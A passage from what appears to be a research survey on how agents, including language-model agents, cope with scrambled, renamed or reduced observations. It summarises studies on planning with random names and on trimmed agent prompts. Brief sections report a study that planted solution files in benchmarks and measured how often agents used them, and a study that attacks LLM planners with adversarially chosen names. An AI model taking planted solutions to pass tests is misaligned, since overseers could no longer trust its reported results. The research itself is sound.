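The transformer learned differently depending on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, it memorised them all and did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognise which training task they came from, so it improved on those tasks but not on new ones. With at least 8,192 (2¹³) tasks and a large enough network, it began to learn new tasks from their examples.

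A classifier that saw only one image at a time never made this transition. The number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size, as one would expect if it were memorising them.

The table gives the accuracy of several methods on new tasks after 99 examples. All but gradient descent had previously trained on scrambled MNIST tasks. One of them uses a network designed to be invariant to the order of inputs and outputs. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

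| Images | Transformer | LSTM | Built-in invariance | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73.7% | 25.4% | 79.0% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 28.1% | 68.5% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 24.1% | 14.8% |

The transformer had never trained on clothing, but it learned to classify clothing better than gradient descent did from the same examples. It came fairly close to the performance of the network with built-in invariance, so varied training can provide much of the benefit of a specially designed architecture. The LSTM did much worse. Kirsch and colleagues found that a network's memory size predicted its ability to learn in context better than its parameter count did.

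Scrambling also destroys the spatial layout of an image, and a method that can't use assumptions about layout learns little from 99 photographs. Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues passed the images through a network trained on ordinary photographs and scrambled the network's output instead of the images.

Too much variety can also stall training. The transformer often made almost no progress for tens of thousands of steps before its error suddenly fell, and this plateau lasted longer with more tasks. Larger batches shortened it. Keeping the labels in one fixed arrangement for part of each batch removed the plateau, apparently because the network could start by memorising something easy. The network still learned the general method afterwards.

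### Scrambled observations and actions

*Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Schroecker and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to control. At the start of each episode, the system picked one of six simulated control tasks and drew two random matrices. One mixed the observation into 12 numbers, and the other translated the agent's two output numbers into actions. The agent also received its reward as an input but was not told which task it was in, so it had to infer from the reward and the scrambled observations what it was controlling and how.

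The agents used either an LSTM or a structured state-space model, a type of recurrent network that handles long sequences efficiently. The state-space model learned faster and reached higher returns. Without further training, it also did well on some of five new, randomly scrambled tasks. It failed to swing up a pendulum, a task whose observations, actions and rewards were all unfamiliar. All the agents trained with scrambling, so these comparisons do not show how much scrambling contributed to the transfer. Training took two billion steps on 64 specialised chips.

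A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence of learning in context. Lu and colleagues gave agents 16 consecutive attempts at balancing a pole. The agents couldn't see any velocities, and the scrambling stayed the same across attempts. Performance improved from one attempt to the next. When the researchers extended the test to 32 attempts, the state-space model continued to do well, while a standard recurrent network seemed to have overfitted to the 16 it had trained on.

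How the scrambling matrices are drawn may matter as well as the amount of scrambling. Lu and colleagues drew each matrix independently. In *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Hayase, Collins and Inoue (2025) instead multiplied several matrices from a small set. With two base matrices and products of eight, for example, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences. Sequences that begin the same way share the first part of their product, so the scramblings form a tree. Hayase and colleagues hoped this would suit tasks in which possible futures also branch.

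The agents trained on several memory tasks and were then tested, without random scrambling, on one left out of training. The table gives results for a standard recurrent network, averaged over ten training runs. "Peak" is the highest score reached during training and "final" is the score at the end.

| Task left out | Independent, peak | Structured, peak | Independent, final | Structured, final |
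|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole without velocities | 2.90 | 4.08 | 2.10 | 3.63 |
| Higher Lower (card guessing) | 0.18 | 2.13 | −1.84 | 0.65 |
| Minesweeper | −1.31 | −0.69 | −1.64 | −0.89 |
| Repeat First | −4.88 | −4.48 | −8.24 | −8.21 |
| Repeat Previous | −7.66 | −6.04 | −11.61 | −6.81 |

Structured scrambling helped in four of the five tasks and made little difference in Repeat First. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, because Hayase and colleagues used scores on the left-out task to identify the best number of matrices to multiply, which ranged from two to eight. They also prove that multiplying more matrices reduces one measure of the scrambled inputs' complexity. But the longest products were not always best, so they conclude that reduced complexity cannot fully explain the advantage.

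### Swapping features during training

A designer may want an agent to depend less on exact positions without ignoring them entirely. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes a milder shuffle that acts inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a coarse grid in which each cell represents what the network has detected in one part of the image. During training, the method goes through the cells in random order and, with some probability, swaps each cell's entire contents with those of a neighbour. The swapping is turned off after training.

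The idea is that a good action usually remains good if objects move slightly. If jumping is right when an enemy is two cells away, it is probably still right when the enemy is a little nearer or higher. Swapping cells deep in the network moves whole features, such as an enemy, while swapping pixels in the original image would mostly damage them. The swaps also weaken chance links between reward and a decoration's exact position.

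A network trained on MNIST digits classified 81.6% of images correctly when tested on USPS, a different collection of digits. Feature swapping raised this to 91.2%, while dropout, which switches off random units in training, lowered it to 77.7%. The researchers report that feature swapping also improved generalisation in Procgen games. It would not remove a shortcut like the wall pattern in the two-door task, because that pattern stays informative wherever it appears in the image.

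### When the order of events matters

An agent's memory can also ignore order, in this case the order of events in time. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *SplAgger*, study agents that have to work out which of many tasks they are in. Suppose the agent sees the full state s at each step, takes action a and receives reward r. Its belief about the task M is then

P(M | history) ∝ P(M) ∏ₜ P(aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, M).

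Each factor describes one transition, and their product is the same in any order. In principle, the agent could therefore pool its transitions with a sum, an average or a maximum, much as the sensory-neuron agent pools its channels.

This argument fails when something hidden changes over time. In the earlier example with two lamp flashes and a treasure that may switch sides, a left flash followed by a right flash gives a belief of 0.34 that the treasure is on the left, while the opposite order gives 0.66. An agent that only counted the flashes would have a belief of 0.5 in both cases.

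Beck and colleagues found that pooling helped in two tests of long-term memory, where a recurrent network failed to learn the best policy in the time available. Recurrent networks tend to give more weight to recent events, while pooling treats all events alike. In a maze where the agent had to judge whether a signal appeared 50% or 70% of the time, average pooling worked better than max pooling, which records that something happened but not how often.

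In a navigation task called the Planning Game, however, a recurrent network learned faster than a memory that pooled transitions with a maximum. The agent has to reach a series of goals in an unfamiliar environment. The best policy doesn't require the order of past events, but an easier, less efficient one does. Under that policy, the agent explores every location in sequence and starts again each time it reaches a goal, so its actions depend on whether it has just reached one. Beck and colleagues found that agents with a recurrent part learned this intermediate policy first and improved on it later. Pooling alone made it hard to learn.

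Their agent, SplAgger, uses both kinds of memory. It runs a recurrent network over the history, pools half of the outputs and passes the other half on unchanged. It matched or outperformed the alternatives in every task, though with only three training runs for each.

Beck and colleagues then hid the agent's location in the Planning Game, so that it observed only whether it was at the goal. The recurrent network still learned to search the environment in sequence, but the agent that only pooled its transitions did not. Transitions no longer recorded where they had happened, so an agent could keep track of its search only by remembering the order of its moves.

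## Renamed symbols and the loss of familiar meaning

Renaming an agent's inputs changes what things are called or what they look like, whereas shuffling them changes where each reading arrives. Renaming makes no difference to an agent that starts with no prior knowledge, but people and language models already associate words and pictures with certain uses. For example, a person who sees a key and a door has a good idea of what to do next. Renaming can remove these associations without changing the task's rules.

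### One action with two sets of names

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is a standard notation for planning tasks. Suppose a truck can drive between connected cities. In PDDL, the action might look like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?x ?y - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?x) (connected ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?y) (not (at ?t ?x))))
```

The truck must be at city x, and x must be connected to y. Afterwards, the truck is at y and no longer at x. Here is the same action with random strings:

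```
(:action q7vxk
  :parameters (?a - m2rdw ?b ?c - z9hpt)
  :precondition (and (f4jno ?a ?b) (k8sye ?b ?c))
  :effect (and (f4jno ?a ?c) (not (f4jno ?a ?b))))
```

A classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions by applying the rules, would treat the two versions alike. A reader who knows about trucks would find the first much easier, because they already know the routine of loading, driving and unloading. In the second, they would have to work everything out from the preconditions and effects.

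Whether renaming removes information depends on what the agent has been told. A PDDL task comes with all its rules, so an ideal planner loses no information when the names change. But in a video game without instructions, a picture of a key is evidence about the rules. In epistemic POMDP terms, the picture changes the probabilities of the environments the player might be in. Replacing the key with a plain block removes that evidence.

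### A game without familiar objects

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on such evidence. They built versions of a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Players received no instructions, and no reward until they finished. A new group of 120 people played each version, and all versions had the same rules and shortest route.

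The masked version replaced the objects with plain coloured blocks. In the reversed version, the enemy and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. Other versions hid the objects among decoy blocks or filled the empty space with textures that resembled platforms and ladders.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
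|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Masked objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Reversed meanings | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Masked objects among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Camouflaged platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Camouflaged, and no two platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |

Nearly everyone in the original game reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 players did in the masked version. They also took longer to reach the door once they had the key, even as a share of their total playing time. This suggests that players of the original game had used the pictures to infer its goal as well as which objects to avoid.

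Reversing the meanings slowed players more than masking them did, because they had to unlearn a wrong expectation. When Dubey and colleagues hid all the visual cues at once, players took an average of 20 minutes and died 40 times. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay to encourage others to finish.

Unlike people, a reinforcement learning agent that started with no prior knowledge showed no significant change in learning time in versions that removed the meanings of objects, added decoys or camouflaged the platforms. The agent used an algorithm that encourages exploration when rewards are rare, and it played a smaller game because the main one was too hard for it. The lack of change supports the view that people struggled because they had lost familiar cues, not because the altered screens were more complex. The evidence is limited, though, since the averages covered only five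 training runs per version, all of them successful.

The agent did take nearly twice as long when similar platforms no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which responds to similar patterns in similar ways wherever they appear. An agent's design can therefore build in assumptions about what it sees, even if the agent has no prior experience of objects such as keys.

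Even without familiar pictures, people needed far fewer actions than the agent. In the smaller game that the agent played, people needed about 3,000 actions with the original pictures and 6,500 with new textures, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. People could still rely on other knowledge, such as how gravity works and what the arrow keys do. In the main game, reversing the controls or turning the screen on its side raised their average time to about 3 minutes.

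Familiar meaning can also make people explore too little. In a game with a robot and a princess, 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) adapted the human study to a learner that gets its expectations from another model. A vision-language model, which interprets images, scored the learner's past experiences, and the scores determined which ones the learner practised on most. The researchers altered only the images given to this model, either drawing familiar objects as other ones, such as keys as lava, or replacing them with abstract patterns. Both changes slowed learning and lowered final success, although the learner's own observations and the task stayed the same.

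### Planning with random names

Language models can bring their expectations to a task directly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026) gave several models 360 newly generated PDDL tasks, 45 from each of eight domains, including stacking blocks, running a lift and pushing boxes in the puzzle Sokoban. Each model received two solved examples from other domains and had one attempt per task, without tools. A separate program checked its plan. The researchers then replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects with random strings.

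| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 | 0% |

The rules were complete in both versions, so the large drops in performance show that the models relied on the names, but not that they could only match familiar words. GPT-5 still solved 152 tasks without the familiar names, while GPT-4.1 solved none.

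The smaller drops are less certain because each model had only one attempt per task. In some domains, scores rose after renaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 31 to 41 solved tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects tools to tighten nuts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 30 to 34 in a delivery domain. If changes of this size are mostly chance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall drop of 14 tasks could be partly chance too.

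The number of solved tasks also doesn't show how much reasoning they took. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced many more reasoning tokens, the pieces of text in which it works through a problem, when the names were random, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It would probably have solved fewer tasks with a tighter limit. Comparing success with the two sets of names at several fixed limits could test this.

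### Names chosen to mislead

Random strings have no familiar meaning, but other names can suggest a misleading meaning. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) compared random English words with names that an automated search had selected because they made plans fail. A symbolic solver confirmed that the renamed tasks still had solutions. The table gives success rates when the models had to write a whole plan without feedback.

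| Task | Model | Original names | Random words | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to an object | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Stack blocks | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Stack blocks | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The misleading names usually did far more damage than random words, although the difference was small when o4-mini stacked blocks. They also lowered the success of two other models, Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b. These results show how much harm badly chosen names can do, but because the search selected names for causing failure, they can't be used to estimate how often a model would fail with unusual names in practice.

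Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to infer an ordinary name for each misleading one from the task description. It recovered most of the meanings, and its plans usually succeeded when it used the translated names. The descriptions therefore contained enough information to interpret most of the names, but the model was much less reliable when it had to interpret them and plan at the same time. Translating unfamiliar names before planning might be a useful safeguard, though the experiment tested it only on simple tasks.

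Feedback also helped in two tasks. When DeepSeek-R1 chose one action at a time and saw the result, its success rate with misleading names rose from 14% to 53% in the door task and from 29% to 92% in the task of going to an object. But in block stacking, it fell from 33% to 16%.

Ordinary names can also mislead a model when the rules are unusual. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, found this in a farming game whose description accidentally left out some rules. Under the written rules, a player who bought or grew something lost any goods of other types. Gemini models predicted that the player would keep them, as common sense suggests, and so got the next state wrong.

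### Lost meaning and lost track

Renaming can make a task harder for reasons other than lost meaning. An agent has to remember which string stands for which thing, and some strings are easier to confuse than others. Świechowski and colleagues tested this by asking models to predict the exact state of a game after five moves, using 35 games with formal rules. The table gives the share of states that Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted without error.

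| Names in the rules | Fully correct |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% |
| Random strings | 64.3% |
| Numbered placeholders (term1, term2, ...) | 58.3% |
| Unrelated ordinary words | 52.3% |

All three replacements removed the original meanings, but the drops ranged from 9 to 21 percentage points. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that unrelated words introduced conflicting meanings and that the placeholders were too similar. The gap between original names and placeholders also grew as the game got longer, from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 after ten. This fits the idea that the model sometimes loses track of a symbol and carries the mistake forward.

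The results also depend on how success is measured. On a score that gives credit for partly correct states, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with random strings (0.898) than with the original names (0.865).

In the interactive game in *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026), an agent has to open a set of locked doors with a limited number of actions. It can search for the keys one by one or discover which two parts combine into a machine that produces them. *Lomekwi* gives the doors, keys, parts and machine new labels in every episode so that the agent cannot rely on what it knows from other games.

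Claude Opus attempted 40 episodes with each of three types of label, which were nonsense words, random strings and single letters. It did best with single letters, solving 26 episodes with no invented facts or tracking errors. None of the labels had a useful meaning, so something else must have caused the differences between them.

A tester who wants to know how much a model relies on meaning should therefore try several kinds of meaningless name. If such names can only add difficulties of their own, the smallest drop in performance is the best estimate of the effect of losing meaning. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the drop in fully correct predictions due to lost meaning would be at most about 9 points, while a test with only unrelated words would have suggested 21.

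It also matters whether the new names are used consistently. In the PDDL example, the same string replaces "truck" everywhere. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reworded only the instructions for ScienceWorld, a text game. When synonyms replaced object names, the average score of four small language-model agents fell from 50.9 to 29.9. Rewording the actions left it between 50.4 and 52.2. Synonyms keep the familiar meaning but break the exact match between the instruction and the object the agent finds, so the drop shows that the agents relied on particular words more than on their meaning.

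### Recognising a familiar puzzle

A model may do well with random names because it recognises the puzzle from its rules and recalls how to solve it. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning. The model consistently identified four of the eight renamed domains, including block stacking and Sokoban, but never the other four. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by 7 in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success depended on recognition, one might expect a larger drop in the domains it did not identify.

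Comparing the groups across models makes this check less conclusive.

| Model | Four domains Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Other four domains |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 lost a much larger share of their solved tasks in the domains that Gemini recognised. Renaming may do more harm in those domains. If so, recognition could have protected Gemini from a larger drop there. Recognition cannot explain the 134 tasks that Gemini solved in the other domains, unless Gemini recognised those domains without mentioning it.

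*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) varied how easy a game was to recognise. It disguised tic-tac-toe in several ways. In one, players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers fit on a magic square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

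Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so a player who takes 2, 5 and 8 has completed a diagonal. Models often recognised the game in this form, but much less often when it appeared as a story or in a modified version of the number game. They still played about equally well. Recognising the game therefore seems to have made little difference to how well they played, even when the model mentioned the original game in its reasoning.

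A score may also stay the same because the original names were never useful. In the text game *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), models study past adventures to work out which weapon or sequence of actions defeats each guardian. Replacing meaningful names with nonsense made no difference to GPT-5.4-mini, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with nonsense on tasks that involved choosing an item. But the game's rules are arbitrary. A ranger might require a colossal weapon, for example, which nobody could guess from the name. The result therefore does not show how these models would cope with losing helpful names.

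Renaming may also leave other clues in place. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write programs that predict how partially observable games behave. Giving generic names to the classes in the code it received had no detectable effect on its programs. But performance fell when the researchers withheld more information about what things meant, so renaming the classes alone was a poor test of how much the model relied on meaning.

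## Language-model agents with reduced views of their task

Random names remove the familiar meaning of a planning task but leave all its rules visible. The software around a language-model agent assembles the text the agent receives at each step, and it can also leave out information about the task.

### How a text agent's observation is assembled

Between calls, a language model keeps only what the software puts back into its prompt. Suppose an agent is repairing a program. Its prompt starts with general instructions, descriptions of its tools and the task. The agent writes some reasoning and a command, such as one that runs the tests. The software executes the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, write the history before call k as

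H_k = (P, S₁, …, S_{k−1}), where S_t = (R_t, A_t, O_{t+1}).

P is the fixed opening, R_t is the reasoning at step t, A_t is the action and O_{t+1} is the tool output that follows. This text is also the agent's memory, so cutting old parts removes memory as well as observations.

A designer can cut this text by showing only part of a tool's output, dropping old steps, or replacing the history with a summary. The designer can also remove a command the agent would have used to look something up. Some of these cuts only lower the cost of running a fixed model, while others change what a model learns in training.

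### Shorter prompts for an unchanged model

Wang and colleagues deleted parts of an agent's past reasoning but kept every action and tool output. After each step, a second model predicted each next word in the agent's latest reasoning, and the software deleted the 80% of paragraphs where those predictions were most certain. On 260 coding, office, security and web tasks, average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent processed 25.5% fewer input tokens.

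Further tests suggest that an agent no longer needs its old reasoning once the results are saved elsewhere. Deleting the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to a file did not change its final score, but deleting its most recent reasoning lowered the score. When the researchers hid feedback the agent had already received, the agent took an extra step to get it again. A shorter prompt can therefore lead to a longer run, and deleting all the reasoning did not always save the most computation.

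Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replaced the whole history with a compact state,

s_t = φ(s_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1}).

This has the same form as a belief update, but φ is a Python program that might, for example, keep a list of the rooms the agent has searched. A language model proposes changes to the program, and a genetic search favours versions that use fewer tokens without lowering the agent's success much. The agent may act differently with the compact state, which allows smaller states than if its actions had to stay the same.

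They tested the method in two text games, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). The learned states cut the agent's average input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld. Across ten families of tasks, the success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to +5.3. A large drop in success is therefore unlikely on these tasks, but a state that suits one agent and one set of tasks may leave out information that another agent or set of tasks needs.

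Because the program is readable, a researcher can mask the fields of its state one at a time to find out which ones the agent needs. This test can miss a fact the agent needs if two fields record it, because the agent can still read one when the other is masked.

The acting model's weights stay fixed in both studies, so the results concern what a trained model needs in its prompt. They do not show what it would learn from training on the shorter text.

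### Training on one view and testing on another

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied that question with chains of operations on small tables. Each operation sorts a table, filters its rows, selects columns or changes a column of numbers, and its output is the input to the next operation. At each step, the model sees two recipes, one for the correct next operation and one for another operation from the same chain. It has to choose a recipe and write the matching tool call, and the tools do the calculations.

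The full view shows the contents of every table produced so far. The compact view shows the contents of only the table that the correct next operation needs, and lists the others by name with the word "available" in place of their contents. The recipes and rules are the same in both views.

The researchers used behavioural cloning to train copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 800 correct actions from 50 workflows of 16 operations each. One copy saw these examples in the full view and another in the compact view. Both then attempted 50 new workflows in each view, with up to 32 calls per workflow. The table shows how many workflows they completed for three pairs of training runs.

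| Training run | Full view, tested on full | Full view, tested on compact | Compact view, tested on full | Compact view, tested on compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 24 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 49 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 35 | 46 | 0 | 50 |

The compact-trained models completed every workflow in the compact view and none in the full view. Tested only in the compact view, they would have seemed the better models, much as the wall-follower looked better than the lamp-follower in training. The full-trained models usually worked in both views, though their scores varied a lot between runs.

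One pair of larger models, with 8 billion parameters, gave a similar result. The full-trained model completed all 50 workflows in both views. The compact-trained model completed 49 in the compact view and none in the full view.

Early mistakes that put the model in unfamiliar situations cannot fully explain this failure, because the model also did poorly when Nie and colleagues tested each decision separately, after restoring the correct earlier steps. In the full view, the larger compact-trained model chose the correct action in 336 of 800 decisions, or 42%. Picking a recipe at random and copying it correctly would give about 50%, so the model may have been following a cue that was misleading in the full view.

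The compact view also helped models that had not trained on it. An 8-billion-parameter model with no training on these workflows completed none of 20 long workflows in the full view and 16 in the compact view. A small model trained on four-step workflows in the full view went from 0 to 18 of 20 when switched to the compact view. The compact view made the task much easier, but models trained on it learned a skill that depended on it.

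### How the compact view signals relevance

Nie and colleagues warn that the compact view removes clutter but also hints at the correct recipe, because the software looks up the correct next action to decide which table to show. A model could learn to choose whichever recipe uses the visible table. This shortcut would not help in the full view, where every table is visible.

An ideal agent could work out the next operation in a chain from the names and recipes in the full view. The compact view therefore adds no information in Blackwell's sense, but it leaves the model less to work out.

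The researchers tested how much this signal mattered by adding a hint that named the input of the correct next operation. With the hint, the model trained on four-step workflows completed 7 of 20 long workflows in the full view, up from none, and 19 of 20 in the compact view. A model trained on long workflows in the compact view completed only 1 of 20 in the full view with the hint. None of the models had trained with hints, so they may not have learned to use them. This makes it hard to say how much of the remaining gap is due to the visible contents.

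They also trained models on a view that showed the two newest tables, which can be selected without knowing the correct answer. In three runs, these models completed 38, 44 and 43 of 50 workflows in their own view and only 2 in the full view. They all completed 50 of 50 in the original compact view. However, the newest table in a chain is usually the next input, so recency also signals relevance.

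A separate set of tasks removed the link between the visible table and the correct recipe. At each stage, the model could either sort the current table or remove its negative rows. Removing rows was correct only if the table contained a negative number. The researchers built pairs of workflows that differed in a single cell, which held −1 in one and +1 in the other.

The compact-trained models chose correctly in all 100 test cases when they saw only the current table. In the full view, they got 59 right and solved both versions of 9 of the 50 pairs. The full-trained models got between 49 and 52 right in the full view, which is about chance, so they had not learned the task in the training available.

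The shortcut of choosing the recipe whose table is visible cannot explain these results, because both recipes used that table. However, the compact view still showed the model where to look. A model that has seen only one table's contents has had no practice finding the right table among several. The extra contents, their position and the length of the prompt could all contribute to the difficulty.

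Prompt length alone seems unlikely to explain the failures in the original workflows. Adding eight irrelevant tables to eight-step workflows increased the average prompt from 542 to 2,390 tokens, but a model trained on shorter workflows still made 136 of 160 choices correctly, compared with 138 without the added tables.

Training on both views did not solve the problem in a small pilot. A model trained with half its examples in each view completed 10 of 10 workflows in the compact view but 1 of 10 in the full view. A model trained only on the full view completed 8 of 10 in that view, and one trained with random tables hidden in half its examples completed 6 of 10. Each method had one training run, and both mixtures halved the number of full-view examples, so it is unclear whether more training would help.

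### A different pattern in ScienceWorld

Nie and colleagues also trained a model with 27 billion parameters on ScienceWorld. The table shows how often it chose the same action as a reference solution, and how many of 30 attempts at separate test tasks it completed. Both columns combine three training runs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Agreement with reference | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | Full view | 79.4% | 7 of 30 |
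| Full view | Compact view | 75.1% | 0 of 30 |
| Compact view | Full view | 76.9% | 8 of 30 |
| Compact view | Compact view | 78.6% | 6 of 30 |

Here the model trained on the compact view kept its skill when given the full view, while the model trained on the full view failed when given the compact one. The counts are small, and the model, the tasks and how the software built the two views all differ from the table workflows. Nie and colleagues have not yet documented exactly what each ScienceWorld view contained. The experiment therefore cannot explain the difference, but it is a reason not to expect that skills learned from a compact view will always fail elsewhere.

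### Discoveries that agents do not use

An agent can also have information in its prompt and not use it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions into three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, and SWE-Bench, where they fix software bugs, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working directory. In AppWorld, where agents manage emails, calendars and similar apps, the help text described a command that returned the solution.

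The researchers counted how often the solution appeared in an agent's prompt and how often the agent then opened, ran or requested it. The table gives the range across three models.

| Benchmark | Solution appeared | Agent used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% of runs |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b in AppWorld. It saw the description of the solution command in 97.5% of runs but called the command in only 0.5%. Although the solution contained everything the agent needed, its success rate was 43.1% with the solution available and 40.5% without it. Hiding the solution would therefore have made little difference to this agent's success rate.

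Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. An agent might also leave a solution file alone because using it looks like cheating, and the rates alone can't rule this out. But other results are harder to explain that way. When the researchers gave agents a text-editing tool as well as the command line, the agents solved more SWE-Bench tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had found. An agent that was avoiding cheating should do so with or without an editor. Agents also used more of the solutions they found when they reasoned more. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of them with a low reasoning budget and 46% with a high one.

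Training affected this behaviour too. One version of a model was trained on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. Both then attempted AppWorld tasks with the solution command available.

| Training tasks | Success, one attempt | Success within ten attempts | Used solution, one attempt | Used solution within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 44.2% | 65.8% | 3.7% | 26.9% |
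| Broader range | 34.5% | 69.0% | 6.3% | 41.5% |

The AppWorld-trained model did better on a single attempt, but it used the solution less and did slightly worse over ten attempts. Narrow training seems to have taught it to follow an efficient routine and make less use of what it found along the way.

### Withheld boards, withheld commands and changed prompts

Hiding information from a language model usually means changing its instructions too. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, show how much this can matter. Their benchmark, XiangqiBench, contains 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the model's side can force checkmate against a strong chess program.

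In the "Sighted" setting, the model received the board and a list of legal moves after every move. It could also use a simulator to try a sequence of moves on a copy of the board, though it had to supply the opponent's replies itself. In the "Restricted" setting, it saw the board once and then only reports of each move, and had no simulator. Across 12 models, the average win rate fell from 4.15% to 1.82%.

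The Restricted prompt also described the standard opening position, which was not the position the model had to play, so this result may not be due only to the difficulty of tracking a board from memory. Of the first-turn moves that the software rejected as illegal in this setting, 70.5% would have been legal only from the standard opening, compared with 2.6% in the Sighted setting.

Chai and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which every version used the same basic prompt. They varied whether the model saw the board after each move, and whether it could use the simulator and the commands for viewing the board and listing legal moves. They tested each of two models on the positions it had won at least once in the Sighted setting (20 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 21 for GPT-5.5), with three attempts per position. The last row gives the original Restricted results on the same positions.

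| Board after each move | Commands | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Yes | No | 33.3% | 25.4% |
| No | Yes | 35.0% | 34.9% |
| No | No | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| Original Restricted setting | | 20.0% | 9.5% |

Both models won almost as often without the board or the commands as with them. Most of the original drop on these positions must therefore have come from something else, probably the misleading prompt and other differences in feedback. One such difference came from a software error in the main experiment, which made the feedback indicate that no move gave check. The researchers had corrected the error by the second experiment.

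When the models could see the board, removing the commands lowered win rates by about 15 points. The loss of the simulator probably caused this drop, since the models almost never used the other commands when the board was visible. Removing the commands did not lower the win rate when the board was hidden. Chai and colleagues had only three attempts per position, so they do not try to explain why the two results differ. The results also provide little evidence about weaker models, many of which made far more illegal moves when they could not see the board.

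### Predicting observations during training

Designers can also change how a model learns from its observations without hiding any of them. When a language model trains on recordings of another agent's work, it normally learns to predict only the agent's reasoning and commands. Researchers "mask" the tool outputs, which means excluding them from the training loss, the error that training reduces. The model still reads these outputs.

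Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, removed this mask. Their method, ActObs, minimises

−[Σ_A log p(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎) + λ Σ_O log p(yᵢ | y₍<ᵢ₎)] / (|A| + λ|O|),

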